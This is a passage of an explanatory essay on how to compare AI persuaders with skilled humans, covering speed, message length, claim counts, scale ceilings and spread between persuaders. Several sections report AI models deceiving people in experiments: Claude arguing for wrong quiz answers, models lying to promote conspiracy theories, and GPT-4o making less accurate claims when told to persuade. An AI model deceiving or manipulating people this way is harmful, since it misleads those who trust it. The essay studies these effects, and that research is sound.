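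Five humans therefore outranked the model, while in the 2026 conversations no human estimate exceeded the AI's. The newer models are more capable, which may explain all of the contrast, but the tasks also differed. Exposing a flaw in an opponent's case can win a debate, but exposing one in the persuadee's own view may only cause offence. Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had declared the winner, so winning a debate and changing minds are related. However, raters may have adjusted their opinions to match their verdicts.

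In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, an AI built for debating, faced Harish Natarajan, a former European champion, on whether to subsidise preschools. Audience support for the AI's side fell from 79% to 62%, while support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%. Yet 58% of the audience thought the AI had done more to enrich their knowledge, compared with 20% for Natarajan. The scoring favoured Natarajan, since a side that starts at 79% has few people left to win over. The debate was also spoken, so delivery mattered in a way it doesn't in a text chat.

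Canvassers persuade ordinary people one at a time, so they seem a better choice than debaters. Field experiments in the United States have found that long conversations with canvassers can change political attitudes for months. But the experiment had them persuade people by text and didn't let them choose whom to talk to. Canvassers usually work face to face, where they can smile, notice impatience and adjust their tone, and where a passer-by may find it harder to refuse them. Street fundraisers can also give up quickly on someone who isn't interested and approach someone else.

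It is uncertain how much the medium matters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and an experiment in which adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive. These findings suggest that typing put the canvassers at less of a disadvantage than one might expect. But a political video isn't a conversation, and no one has tested the same canvassers against AI in person, by phone and by text. For now, the result is good evidence about canvassers in text chats but weaker evidence about canvassers in person.

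The contest is still relevant despite being restricted to text, because campaigns text voters, charities write to supporters, and strangers argue about politics on social media every day. In those settings, a canvasser who is brilliant in person but ordinary in writing is an ordinary persuader, so a text-only comparison with AI is the right one.

The selected laypeople have the least impressive titles of the three expert groups but arguably the best claim to expertise at this task, because they earned their places by persuading strangers online. They did about as well as the professional canvassers. The natural next step would be to hold the same tournament among several hundred debaters, canvassers and other professionals, and test only the winners against AI. The team chose its debaters and canvassers for their careers, so a group selected by both career and tournament would probably be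 harder to beat than any in the study.

Other professions might also supply stronger opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test salespeople, negotiators or politicians. A salesperson learns to find out what a customer wants before making an offer, and a negotiator can make concessions that change what the other side stands to gain. A politician's skill may lie in building support over years and choosing which issues to raise. An experiment that fixes the proposal in advance and allows only one 15-minute conversation gives these professionals little chance to use those skills.

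The team also didn't test the friends, relatives and doctors whom people already trust. Most of them would probably be no better than a random layperson at persuading a stranger, so researchers would have to choose a different person for each persuadee. They could ask each persuadee to nominate someone whose judgement they respect, then randomly assign the persuadee to talk to that person or to the AI.

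## Whether to equalise speed, length and tools

In the 2026 experiments, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Other comparisons have had similar gaps. In a University of British Columbia experiment, GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two by a human persuader, according to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025).

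The AI therefore had much higher throughput, meaning it produced much more text per unit of time. Researchers could treat this as part of its persuasive ability, or as an advantage they should remove before comparing skill.

### An AI at human speed

The second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues included an AI that had to match the debaters' speed and message length. Speed was simple to control, since software could delay each reply by a random time averaging about 92 seconds. Length was harder, because the models followed a requested word count only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The team therefore reset each model's target every day, so that its average over the whole experiment would match the debaters':

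new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned sample already collected. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its sample, its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words.

The estimated difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 pp (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6 pp), so either side could have been ahead by a point or so. The unrestricted AI beat the same debaters by 4.1 pp. Because software randomly assigned persuadees to the slowed or the unrestricted AI, the 4.2 pp difference between the two versions is good evidence that the restrictions reduced the AI's effect.

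The experiment can't show how much shorter replies and slower replies each contributed to making the AI less persuasive, because no version of it wrote 294 words slowly or 51 words instantly. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest whatever the reply contains.

The slowed AI may also have written weaker short messages than it could have. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that telling a model to write less can make it less persuasive. The AI's instruction to persuade with information may suit 300 words better than 50. Debaters spent the 95 seconds thinking and typing, while the AI's reply was held back. An AI that used the time to write several drafts and pick the best, as the Zurich team's did on Reddit, might have beaten the debaters even at their pace.

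### What coaching added

The debaters who tied with the slowed AI had received unusual help. Of the original 56, 43 came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written in their place at any point in their earlier conversations. The tool also showed them how far each of those conversations had moved the persuadee, which was the first feedback they had received on how persuasive they were.

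Coaching lengthened the debaters' messages by about ten words, or 19%, and increased the number of checkable claims they made by 54%, from about three per conversation to between four and five. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +2.5 pp. Coaching may not have made them more persuasive, or it may have closed up to about half of their gap to the AI.

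Even a clear gain would have been hard to attribute to the tool. The study had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so practice could have produced the same improvement, and the 43 who came back may have differed from the 13 who didn't. The small gain does fit the idea that the debaters were limited by how much they could type, since they could learn from the AI which points to make but could not learn in eight hours to type five times as much.

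### Whether facts explain the difference

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets the AI put more facts into a conversation. They used software to extract every checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and test it with a web search. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12.

Persuadees' ratings of their partners support the same conclusion. When the team slowed the AI, its ratings for argument strength and for how much people learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Its ratings for enjoyment and for making people feel understood fell by about half as much.

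The number of checkable claims also predicted persuasive effects across 13 human and AI conditions. In the first version of the paper, it accounted for 89% of the variation between conditions. A relationship this close is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't establish that the claims themselves persuaded people. Conditions with more claims also had longer messages, which may have been better organised or sounded more confident. The 13 averages also don't show whether, within a condition, the conversations with the most claims were the most persuasive.

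The paper also reports 89% for the human conditions alone, but this is weak independent confirmation. The first two experiments had only four human conditions, and two of those were the same debaters before and after coaching. If there were no relationship, four points would still show a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time.

The number of claims doesn't easily explain the tie. The AI gained 4.2 pp when it went from 12 claims to 37, which is about 1.6 doublings, or about 2.6 pp per doubling. At that rate, the slowed AI, with 12 claims, should have beaten the coached debaters, with four or five, by more than 3 pp, but it didn't beat them at all. This calculation is rough because the delay also changed, but it suggests that the debaters got more out of each claim, perhaps because they chose better ones or fitted them more closely to what the persuadee had said. When the team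 adjusted for the number of claims across all conditions, humans were 1.4 pp ahead of AI, though the interval, from −0.1 to +3.0 pp, just includes zero.

Experiments that vary what an AI writes give better evidence about the cause. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, randomly assigned different instructions to AI persuaders and compared the average number of claims under each instruction with people's attitudes afterwards. More claims were again associated with more persuasion. Random assignment rules out differences between audiences as the explanation, but an instruction to give facts can also change a message's tone and structure.

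In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of an AI at a time in conversations about conspiracy theories. The ordinary version reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced it by only 3.8 points. An AI told to be as brief as possible wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer claims than the ordinary version, but did no worse, reducing belief by 13.8 points.

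This result may differ from the one with the slowed AI because the two cuts were very different in size. The 2026 restriction removed about two-thirds of the claims and five-sixths of the words per message. The brief AI in the conspiracy experiment kept most of its evidence and mainly dropped the friendly remarks. The conspiracy experiment could also detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, and would probably have missed a loss of 1 or 2. Together, the two studies suggest that evidence matters more than length, and that an AI can lose some of its evidence without becoming much less persuasive.

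### Facts that need not be true

The total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. One might expect the reverse if people were learning from good evidence. But people can rarely check what they read during a 14-minute chat, so a false statistic may persuade them as well as a true one.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when researchers told it to persuade with facts instead of tactics such as storytelling. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Models told to give only accurate information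 were much worse at promoting conspiracies.

Researchers may also want to equalise honesty, because a canvasser who won't invent a figure has fewer claims available than an AI that will. Dishonesty probably doesn't explain the whole AI lead, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human groups, though others were far less accurate. A comparison limited to the most accurate models would show how much of the lead remains.

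### The case for leaving the AI at full speed

Anyone who uses an AI to persuade uses the whole system, including its speed. A voter who argues with a campaign's chatbot will receive 300 words at once. Even if a slower chatbot would have been less persuasive, that doesn't change the effect on the voter's opinion. Similarly, chess programs that beat world champions examine millions of positions per second, and people call them superhuman without first slowing them to a human rate.

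Speed also involves more than fast typing, because to make 37 relevant claims about the state pension age, a persuader has to know them and connect them to what the other person has just written. The debaters did an average of eight hours of paid research on the issues and still used about three checkable claims per conversation. Techdirt attributes the AI's success to its range of knowledge and how quickly it can present that knowledge, and points out that both are still improving. On this view, taking away the AI's speed would take away part of its ability to persuade.

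### The case for equal speed

The opposing case is that the result shows the AI produces more text, not that it judges people better. The title of a Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), means that AI persuades by drowning people, not by understanding them. A persuader with 50 words has room for perhaps one argument, so insight should matter most in choosing the right one for a particular person. If the AI understood people better than champion debaters do, it should have kept some of its lead under those conditions.

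An AI that out-persuades people by supplying more evidence is less mysterious than the superhuman persuader many people imagine, which knows what will move each of us. People could match such an AI's evidence by other means, such as prepared material or a team of researchers. *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, similarly suggests that humans might reduce conspiracy beliefs about as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

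The two cases answer different questions. If the question is what an AI will do to people in text chats, throughput belongs to the persuader in *E*(persuader, audience, conditions, outcome), and the full lead is the right figure. A test of whether AI understands persuasion better than humans do should treat throughput as a condition and equalise it. The relevant result is then the tie, which gives no sign of superhuman judgement. The tie doesn't show poor judgement either, since matching coached champions at 51 words per message would have been remarkable if the unrestricted AI hadn't done even better.

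### Restrictions on the human side

The team also disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could paste in AI-generated text, but this stopped debaters from pasting in answers they had written in advance. With ten fixed issues, many of the same objections recur. A debater with eight hours to prepare could have written 300-word replies to the most common ones and then spent the conversation choosing and adapting them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ban may have slowed people down compared with settings that allow prepared text.

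Persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for their partner's reply, as people can in an ordinary messaging app. An AI doesn't need to type ahead, so the rule restricted only the humans.

Two other possible handicaps didn't matter much. Human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but they didn't become less effective as they went on. Persuadees assigned to a human sometimes waited longer for a partner, but this didn't change the AI's advantage.

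The text format may be the largest restriction on the human debaters. A debater needed 95 seconds to type 54 words, but people speak at about 150 words per minute, so the same debater could have said nearly 240 words in that time, which is close to the AI's 294. If throughput explains the AI's lead, the lead should shrink in a spoken conversation, where an AI can't talk much faster than a person without becoming hard to follow. The debaters would still have to think of enough to say, and speech differs from text in many other ways, including tone of voice. A telephone version of the same contest would be a good test of the throughput explanation.

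The persuaders and persuadees were also strangers. Someone who knows the other person can skip the arguments that won't work, which makes a short message more effective. An AI that makes 37 claims to a stranger can still succeed if most of them have no effect. Meeting as strangers may therefore have disadvantaged the humans more than the AI, although nobody has tested this.

### A skilled human using AI

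The most important missing baseline is a skilled human who can use AI during the conversation. Such a person could ask for a draft, delete weak points, correct mistakes and add anything the draft missed about the person being persuaded. The debaters' coaching tool showed them what the AI would have written, but only for conversations that had already ended.

Pairing a person with an AI is realistic. *AI wants the last word* (Sandle, 2026) describes a growing number of people who consult a chatbot between having a reaction and expressing it. A campaign is also unlikely to forbid its canvassers the tools its opponents use, so its practical choice is between an AI alone and staff who have one.

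The comparison would also help to settle whether the AI's lead comes only from volume. A human with AI drafts could send messages of about 300 words, though not instantly. At an ordinary reading speed of around 240 words per minute, just reading a draft of that length takes more than a minute. The result could go three ways:

- If the pair beat the AI alone, people would be contributing something that the AI lacks, such as a better sense of which arguments suit the persuadee.
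- If the two did equally well, human judgement would be adding nothing measurable to the AI's text.
- If the pair did worse, the human's changes or the extra delay would be doing harm.

To distinguish harmful changes from harmful delay, researchers would need another version of the AI that writes at full length but waits as long as the human does. This version would also show how much of the loss at human speed came from waiting. If the human-AI pair won, the AI would still be superhuman in the sense of beating unaided people, but the most persuasive system available would include a human.

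### Whether people know they are talking to an AI

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell persuadees whether their partner was human. They also didn't ask them to guess, because most persuadees had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Withholding the label keeps it from influencing the comparison, but people often work out for themselves whether their partner is an AI. In the 2025 quiz, about nine in ten of Claude's partners identified it as one.

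Such guesses could help the AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino and Jung, 2026, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

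Their explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they think they can't persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many described its opinions as fixed in advance. Arguing back usually helps people keep their own view, so people who don't argue back are easier to persuade.

Other studies have found different effects. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people were more critical of a model's arguments when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. Costello and colleagues cite research in which people changed their conspiracy beliefs about as much whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. In *Just the Facts*, they also told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and this did not clearly reduce the effect. The subject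 may matter, because people have little reason to defend a preference for morning exercise against a machine but may argue with anyone about a conspiracy they believe in.

Beliefs about the partner also complicate the result with the slowed AI. Persuadees rated it 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted AI, presumably because it wrote short messages and replied slowly. If people argue back more with partners who seem human, the slowed AI may have lost part of the 4.2 pp because it seemed human rather than because it had less room for facts. Researchers could test this by telling half of the persuadees who talk to the slowed AI that it is an AI. If its effect on that half rose towards that of the unrestricted version, the number of claims would explain less of the AI's lead than it now appears to.

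## How the audience and the scale limit measured differences

In the 2026 experiments, the AI at full speed led the expert humans by four to six points on a 100-point attitude scale. Whether that lead is large depends partly on how large it could have been. The scale stops at 100, so a persuadee who starts at 95 can rise by at most five points. The audience may also include many people whom no persuader could move. If human persuaders all get similar results, an AI can outrank all of them without being far ahead.

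### The end of the scale

Headroom is the distance between a persuadee's starting position and the end of the scale in the direction of persuasion. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who rates a proposal at 70 has 30 points of headroom if the persuader argues for it and 70 if the persuader argues against it. When most persuadees have little headroom, a good persuader and an excellent one get similar results, which is called a ceiling effect.

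The quiz run by Schoenegger and colleagues probably has a ceiling effect, since Claude and the human persuaders both achieved more than 85% compliance when persuading truthfully, which left little room for a difference. Comparing odds instead of percentages allows for this, because odds stretch the scale near its ends. For truthful persuasion, Claude's odds of compliance were 88.6 / 11.4, or 7.8, and the humans' were 85.1 / 14.9, or 5.7, giving an odds ratio of 1.36.

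| Persuader's task | Claude | Humans | Gap | Odds ratio (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 pp | 1.36 (1.1 to 1.7) |
| Argue for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 pp | 1.54 (1.3 to 1.9) |

In percentage points, the gap is three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones, which suggests that Claude's advantage was greater when it lied. But the odds ratios are nearly the same, and their intervals overlap so much that they give no clear evidence of such a difference. The ratios are approximations, because they come from group averages and treat all quiz takers as equally likely to comply. A model fitted to each person's answers would probably give ratios somewhat further from 1.

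Headroom may also explain why the AI's lead in the 2026 attitude data was 8.7 pp among persuadees with low prior agreement but only 3.7 pp among those with high prior agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that the first group started at 30 and the second at 70. They would have had 70 and 30 points of headroom, and the AI's lead would have been about 12% of the headroom in both groups, so headroom alone could explain the whole difference. But people with weak prior agreement may also have had more to learn, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger AI lead among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 pp) than among those who knew more (5.4 pp).

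The end of the scale can't have limited the average effect. An audience that starts at 50 can move up to 50 points, and the AI moved it about 13 on average. Something about the audience itself probably limited the effect instead.

### A bound on the average effect

Persuadability is how far any persuader could move a given audience on a given matter in given conditions. A simple model shows how it limits the differences between persuaders. Suppose that a share *m* of the audience is open to persuasion, that even the best possible persuader would move each of these people by at most *h* points, and that nobody could persuade the rest. The average effect is then

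average effect = *m* × (average movement of the open-minded) + (1 − *m*) × 0 ≤ *m* × *h*

If *m* is 0.4 and *h* is 50, no persuader can have an average effect above 20 pp. A persuader who achieves 60% of that maximum gets 12 pp, and one who achieves 95% gets 19 pp. The 7 pp gap seems small, even though the better persuader has almost no room to improve. If half as many people were open to persuasion, the gap would be 3.5 pp. The maximum still holds if some of the people who aren't open to persuasion move in the wrong direction, since that only lowers the average.

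In real experiments, nobody knows the limit. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect was about 13 pp and the debaters' was 8.3 pp before coaching. If the most that anyone could have achieved with that audience was 14 pp, the AI reached 93% of the limit and the debaters 59%. If the limit was 40 pp, the AI reached 33% and the debaters 21%. The measured lead is the same in both cases. The experiments show only that the limit was at least as high as the AI's effect.

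### Few persuadable people or small changes in everyone

An average effect isn't enough to work out *m* and *h* separately either, since 40% of people moving by 50 points and everyone moving by 20 points give the same average. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) discusses this problem for a Chinese school reform that changed what students learned about politics. A small change in students' answers could mean that few students were persuadable, which would call for better targeting, or that the curriculum persuaded only a small share of those who were, which would call for a better curriculum.

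The political scientist Alexander Coppock defends the picture with a large *m* and a small *h*. His central claim in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019) is that everyone who receives persuasive information updates in the same direction by about the same amount. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 pp, though the effect on vote choice was not statistically significant. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to similar degrees, which fits Coppock's claim. However, the study compared groups, so it can't rule out that each group contained a few people who moved a lot and many who didn't move.

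Other evidence suggests that individuals do differ. In the quiz, compliance with Claude ranged from 10% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each person answered only ten questions, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about √(0.675 × 0.325 / 10), or 15 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(20² − 15²), or about 13 points, for real differences between quiz takers, which is more than the 7.6-point gap between Claude and the human persuaders. Some of those 13 points may reflect how particular conversations went, since one unconvincing lie could make a quiz taker distrust Claude for the remaining questions.

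Researchers have had limited success explaining who resists persuasion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science and logic questions with an adviser that argued for one of two answers. Those who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, were best able to resist. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, had people read arguments about issues such as abortion and gun control. People with extreme initial views changed their minds slightly less on average (0.43) than people with neutral views (0.51), but their changes varied more. So although people who strongly oppose a proposal have the most room to move toward it on the scale, they aren't necessarily the easiest or the hardest to persuade.

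### Persuadability changes with the conditions

Even for a fixed audience, *m* and *h* vary. Election campaigns provide the best field evidence. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, including mail, phone calls and door-to-door canvassing. Their best guess is that contact in the last two months before a general election changed the vote of one person in 800. The most optimistic estimate they consider justified is one in 175.

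Similar contact had a larger average effect, 3.2 pp, in campaigns on ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy and no party label guides them. Contact long before a general election also seemed to change people's minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect later disappeared. Kalla and Broockman think that by election day most voters have heard the arguments they care about and have settled on their party's candidate.

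Their nine original experiments show the role of conditions especially clearly, because one canvassing organisation ran them all and the same staff wrote the scripts. The canvassers had larger effects than usual in a 2015 primary and a 2015 special election, but nearly all of the experiments in the last two months of the 2016 general election found no effect. The organisation's skill had presumably not dropped sharply in a year. The result of a comparison between AI and these canvassers could therefore depend more on which election was chosen than on which AI was tested.

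Some voters may be persuadable even when the average effect is near zero. In a summary written for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the organisation used early experiments to find groups of voters who responded to its canvassers. In one state, concentrating on those groups produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition. This result fits a persuadable minority better than Coppock's account of small, uniform changes, although the method worked only in some elections. The experiments measured how far existing campaigns moved voters, not the limit for every persuader, and Kalla and Broockman accept that campaigns might develop more effective messages.

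Conditions also affect how much people rely on AI in conversation. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on an AI adviser that was always right 67% of the time, and on one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time. In the experiment that compared AI with human advisers, people relied on the AI 83% of the time and on the humans 65%. This 18-point gap was smaller than the 46-point gap between the AI that was always right and the one that was always wrong when people received feedback.

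A short warning can also make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that such a warning reduced the attitude change caused by an AI by about 1.8 points. The AI's effect without a warning varied so much between issues and studies that the researchers had to convert their results into percentage reductions before combining them.

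### How much human persuaders differ

Even a small lead can put an AI above every human if the humans are similarly persuasive. Across the human groups in their first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation between persuaders was 0.7 percentage points. In the same analysis, the AI's effect was 13.9 points and the coached debaters' average was 9.7, so the AI led by 4.2 points, or six standard deviations. If debaters' true effects follow a bell curve, only about one in a billion would match the AI.

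That result describes the AI's rank. The size of its lead is still about four points on a 100-point scale. A runner who beats every rival by a tenth of a second holds the same rank as one who wins by a minute. A claim that AI is superhuman by the best-person standard is also about rank, so it can be true even if the AI changes opinions only slightly more than a good debater does.

The rank depends heavily on the estimated spread, as the next table shows for the same lead of 4.2 pp.

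| Between-persuader spread | Lead in standard deviations | Coached debaters who would match the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 pp | 6.0 | about 1 in a billion |
| 1 pp | 4.2 | about 1 in 75,000 |
| 2 pp | 2.1 | about 1 in 56 |
| 3 pp | 1.4 | about 1 in 12 |

There are good reasons to doubt the 0.7. For the elite debaters before coaching, the statistical model estimated a spread of exactly zero, meaning that their results varied no more than chance would predict. World champions and semi-finalists are unlikely to be exactly equal, so Hackenburg and colleagues used the 0.7 from all the groups instead. But an estimate of zero is weak evidence of a tiny spread, because each debater had only about 18 conversations. The published confidence intervals imply that the results of single conversations vary with a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. With that much variation, a true spread of 2 pp would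 still produce an estimate of zero about one time in five.

The selected laypeople provide a check on the 0.7 pp spread. Members of the top tenth of a bell curve average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so with that spread, even a tournament that ranked everyone perfectly would have found people only 1.2 pp better than average. The winners were 2.5 pp better than the random laypeople. Their larger bonuses and extra practice may account for the rest of the gap. If selection alone produced the whole difference, the spread among ordinary people must be at least 1.4 pp, and more if luck decided some of the places.

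The study's figures also suggest a wider spread in this group. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated that a new selected layperson would have a 0.09% chance of exceeding the AI. Given the AI's lead of almost 7 percentage points, that implies a spread of about 2 percentage points. "Six standard deviations" is therefore a reasonable reading of one uncertain number, but it is safer to conclude that few people like those in the study would match the AI in the same task.

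### Whether text chats hide differences in skill

A possible alternative explanation for the small spread is that people differ greatly in persuasive ability, but a short text conversation gives the best of them no chance to show it. Someone whose strength is reading faces or building trust over several meetings will look ordinary when typing to a stranger 54 words at a time.

The AI moved the same kind of audience about four points further than the coached debaters did, so the audience's limits can't explain why the debaters' results were so close together. The explanation must lie in the debaters or the format. One reason to suspect the format is that the AI tied with the coached debaters when it was held to human speed and length. Those constraints may push even very different persuaders towards similar results, though a single tie could also be a coincidence.

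The format didn't erase all differences, though. Average effects in the same kind of chat ranged from 4.7 pp for random laypeople to 9.7 pp for coached debaters, so skill, effort and preparation made some difference between groups, even if the experiments couldn't detect it between individual debaters. The persuaders' choice of strategy seems to have mattered little. In 71% of human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or attentive questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Such techniques may add little, or they may need more time or a human voice to work.

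Evidence from other media is mixed. Professional ad makers don't have to type replies, yet the effects of their ads in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points on the five-point scale. An ad two standard deviations above the average effect of 0.05 points would move opinion by about 0.19 points, less than 5% of the scale's length. But the standard deviation is larger than the average effect, so the best ads could be several times as effective as a typical one.

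Extreme results require the same caution as the debaters' highest individual scores. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects the largest estimate for any ad in a single week from more than 0.5 points to 0.43.

A few field experiments hint at larger differences in person. In one study collected by Kalla and Broockman, a candidate's door-to-door visits had an effect of 20.7 pp. In a primary election, visits from the candidate had an effect of 42.3 pp and visits from canvassers 18.3 pp. These estimates are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5 to 80 pp for the candidate's visits in the primary. Voters may also value a personal visit from someone they could elect, which would give candidates an advantage unrelated to skill.

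The rival reading is therefore plausible but unproven. To test it, researchers would need to have the same people persuade by text, by phone and face to face, and check whether the spread between persuaders grows. If the true spread were 0.7 pp and single conversations varied by 20 pp, each person would need about 800 conversations before real differences accounted for half of the variation between their averages. If the spread in person were 5 pp, 16 conversations each would be enough.

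### Harder issues and opposed audiences

Choosing issues on which people are further from agreement can leave room for larger differences. The debaters in the 2026 study voted for the policies on which they expected to be most persuasive, and all the other persuaders used the same list. The AI's lead varied from 3.0 to 9.6 pp across the ten issues. Harder issues would test whether the AI can also persuade people when the arguments are less favourable. But if persuasion is too hard, as it may be just before a general election, a strong persuader and a weak one might both have an effect near zero, and this floor effect would prevent the experiment from distinguishing them.

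Researchers can also recruit only people who oppose the proposal. This leaves every participant a lot of room to move up the scale and matches the situation of a campaign that needs converts. But the result then applies only to opponents, and an AI's lead over human persuaders can be large among them but small in the whole population. Even without any persuasion, people who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a higher one the next time, so the control group must consist of opponents selected in the same way.

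### Conversion rates

The share of people who change sides is easier to understand than an average change in attitude points. In the first two 2026 experiments, 48% of the persuadees who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different human groups. Some of those who switched would also have done so after a neutral chat. The AI's lead over the human persuaders by this measure was 16.5 percentage points, which sounds far more impressive than a lead of four to eight points in average attitude.

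A conversion rate depends partly on how many people start near the midpoint. Suppose the midpoint is 50, every opponent starts at 38, and one persuader moves each of them by 10 points while another moves them by 14. The first converts nobody, because everyone ends at 48, while the second moves everyone to 52 and converts them all. A 4-point difference in attitude change therefore produces a difference of 100 percentage points in conversion rate. If all the opponents had started at 10, neither persuader would have converted anyone. Conversion rates are useful when crossing the midpoint has consequences, as it does in a referendum, but they can exaggerate or hide differences in persuasive ability.

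### Odds and share of headroom

Odds suit outcomes with two possible answers, such as the quiz. In terms of odds, a rise from 50% to 60% is equal to a rise from 90% to about 93%, since both multiply the odds by 1.5. Odds have no natural meaning on an attitude scale, because a rating of 70 isn't a 70% chance of anything. They can also make tiny changes near the end of a scale look important.

Economists more often use the persuasion rate, which expresses an effect as a share of the headroom. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, calculate it as

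persuasion rate = (effect / share of people reached) / share not already persuaded

If a mailing raises turnout by 1 percentage point, but only 10% of people received it and 80% would have voted anyway, it persuaded 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%, of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted. This share is the persuasion rate. In a 1998 New Haven experiment, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, but the canvassers reached only 27% of households, so the persuasion rate was 15.6%.

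The persuasion rate measures how well a message worked on the people it could still persuade, but it becomes unstable when few such people remain. If 2% of people are left and the effect is 1 percentage point, an error of half a point changes the rate from 50% to 25% or 75%. The calculation also treats everyone not yet persuaded as persuadable. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) found that the usual formula often overstates the share of people whom a message persuaded. Adjusting for reach is less of a problem in chat experiments because everyone in the analysis has had a conversation.

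The choice of measure matters a lot in the quiz. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so truthful persuaders could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while deceptive ones could lower it by up to 70.2. The gaps in this table differ from the earlier ones because the accuracy scores don't exactly match the compliance rates.

| Measure of Claude's lead in the quiz | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
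|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 4.4 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Odds ratio | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Gap as a share of headroom | 15% | 10% |

In percentage points, Claude's lead was larger for lies than for truths. In odds, it was about equal for both, and as a share of headroom, it was larger for truths. Which measure to use depends on the question. Percentage points are needed to estimate how many people a chatbot will mislead. There is a reason to adjust for headroom when comparing skill across tasks, but the unadjusted figures should be shown too.

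### Costly behaviour

Researchers can also replace ratings with actions that require people to give something up, as in the fundraising experiment. Measurement is still limited, since nobody in that experiment could donate more than the £1 bonus. If people have to give up a lot, few will act and the effects may be too small to compare.

A bigger difficulty is that actions and ratings may measure different things. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether conversations with AI could get people to sign real petitions. The conversations did increase signing, but their effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. Giving people information about the issue had relatively large effects on their attitudes but not on whether they signed, and a combination of strategies worked best for action. An AI that beats debaters at changing opinions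 may therefore have no similar lead at getting people to act, and an AI's lead in fundraising doesn't confirm the size of its lead on attitudes.

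## Arguments over how far persuasion can exceed the best humans

In the 2026 experiments, which used short text chats, AI moved people's opinions a few points further than champion debaters did. Those results don't show how much further any persuader could go. Some people think the best humans are already close to the limit, while others think it is possible to be far more persuasive than they are.

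### Control over anyone, or an edge over the best

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because words don't have that kind of power. People who expect superhuman persuasion often answer with examples of cult leaders and dictators, whose followers gave up their savings, their families and sometimes their lives. Both sides can be right, because Caplan is talking about getting one unwilling person to commit an extreme act with a very short message, while the examples show what some people did after months or years in a movement.

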